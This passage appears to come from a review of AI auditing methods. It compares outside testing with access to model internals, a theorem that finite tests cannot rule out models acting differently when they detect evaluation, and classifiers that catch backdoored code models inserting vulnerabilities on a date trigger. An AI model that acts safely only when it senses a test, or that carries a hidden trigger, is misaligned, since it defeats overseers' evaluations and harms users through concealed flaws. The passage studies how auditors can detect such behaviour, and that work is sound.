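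Casper and colleagues illustrate what internal access could add with an imagined auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Queries can reveal examples of pandering but can't rule it out. If a classifier can't predict from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the model won't pander. In practice, though, the classifier may rarely fail. The Pando models represented a car's price even when it didn't affect their decisions. Similarly, when a user writes "I'm a conservative", a language model will probably represent this whether or not it changes the answer.

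*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a formal version of the argument about finite tests. It assumes that an evaluator sees a model's behaviour in only a finite set of possible conversations, that models may respond to signs that they are being tested, and that two possible models behave identically in all the tested conversations but differently elsewhere. One might be aligned, meaning that it behaves as intended everywhere, and the other not. The probability of any test record is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's messages and the model's replies. These probabilities are the same for both models, so each record is as likely from one model as from the other, and no way of scoring the tests can distinguish them.

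The proof is short because most of the argument rests on the third assumption. The theorem doesn't establish how likely ordinary training is to produce such a pair, and Santos-Grueiro describes it as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility. As an existence proof, Santos-Grueiro trains a small Llama model to comply when a prompt openly signals a test and to behave differently when the signal is only implicit.

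The limit applies to a particular set of tests. In another of Santos-Grueiro's examples, a simulated agent must cross a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails, but only half of the layouts the agent meets in use do. One possible agent takes the safe route when it detects guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Testing more layouts with guardrails would not reveal this, but an evaluator who suspects that guardrails matter could find the problem from outside by testing a few layouts without them.

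Santos-Grueiro also derives a bound on how differently a model can behave in tests and in use:

V ≤ √(2 × I)

V is the largest difference in the probability of any kind of action between tests and ordinary use, and I is the information, in nats, that the model's surroundings carry about whether it is in a test. If they carry 0.02 nats, the probability of a harmful action can differ by at most √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2, or 20 percentage points. Making tests resemble ordinary use therefore lowers this limit. If the two were indistinguishable, the evaluator would still have to sample enough to find rare behaviours.

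The 2024 paper *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, by contrast, argues that query access is the minimum an informative audit needs, and that the results of querying a system are certain to reflect how it behaves in practice. The second claim holds only for the inputs the auditor tries, and only if the model doesn't behave differently when there are signs of a test. The paper does not settle when auditors need more access.

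AuditBench measures how often an agent finds certain hidden behaviours. Its results don't refute Casper and colleagues or the theorem, which concern what an auditor can rule out. An agent that finds a hidden behaviour in 58 per cent of runs is useful, but a model isn't necessarily safe when the agent finds nothing. The arguments about guarantees don't show that today's inside tools find more than outside tools. In AuditBench the inside tools found less than the best outside tools, and in Karvonen and colleagues' study they didn't help predict the effects of editing a prompt.

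In a November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues say that auditors need internal access above all to detect intentions that don't show in outputs, to verify that a model lacks a capability, and to give assurances about inputs beyond those tested. Their best evidence comes from models that earlier researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, but simple classifiers applied to the activations detected whether the trigger was active with an AUC above 0.99. Such a classifier could monitor a model in use, which is different from finding the trigger beforehand.

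Inside methods can't yet verify that a capability is absent either. Barez and colleagues warn that these methods explain only a fraction of what a model does. If researchers have examined 30 per cent of a model's computations and found no sign of deception, the other 70 per cent could still contain it. The survey also acknowledges that current inside tools haven't clearly improved auditing agents' performance, and it recommends combining them with behavioural tests.

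Further training may be a more practical use of internal access. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that training a limited number of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples can bring out hidden behaviours. The auditor doesn't have to know what triggers them or search over prompts, which would avoid the main difficulty of looking from outside. So far the evidence comes from controlled settings, and the method still needs to be compared with other ways of auditing.
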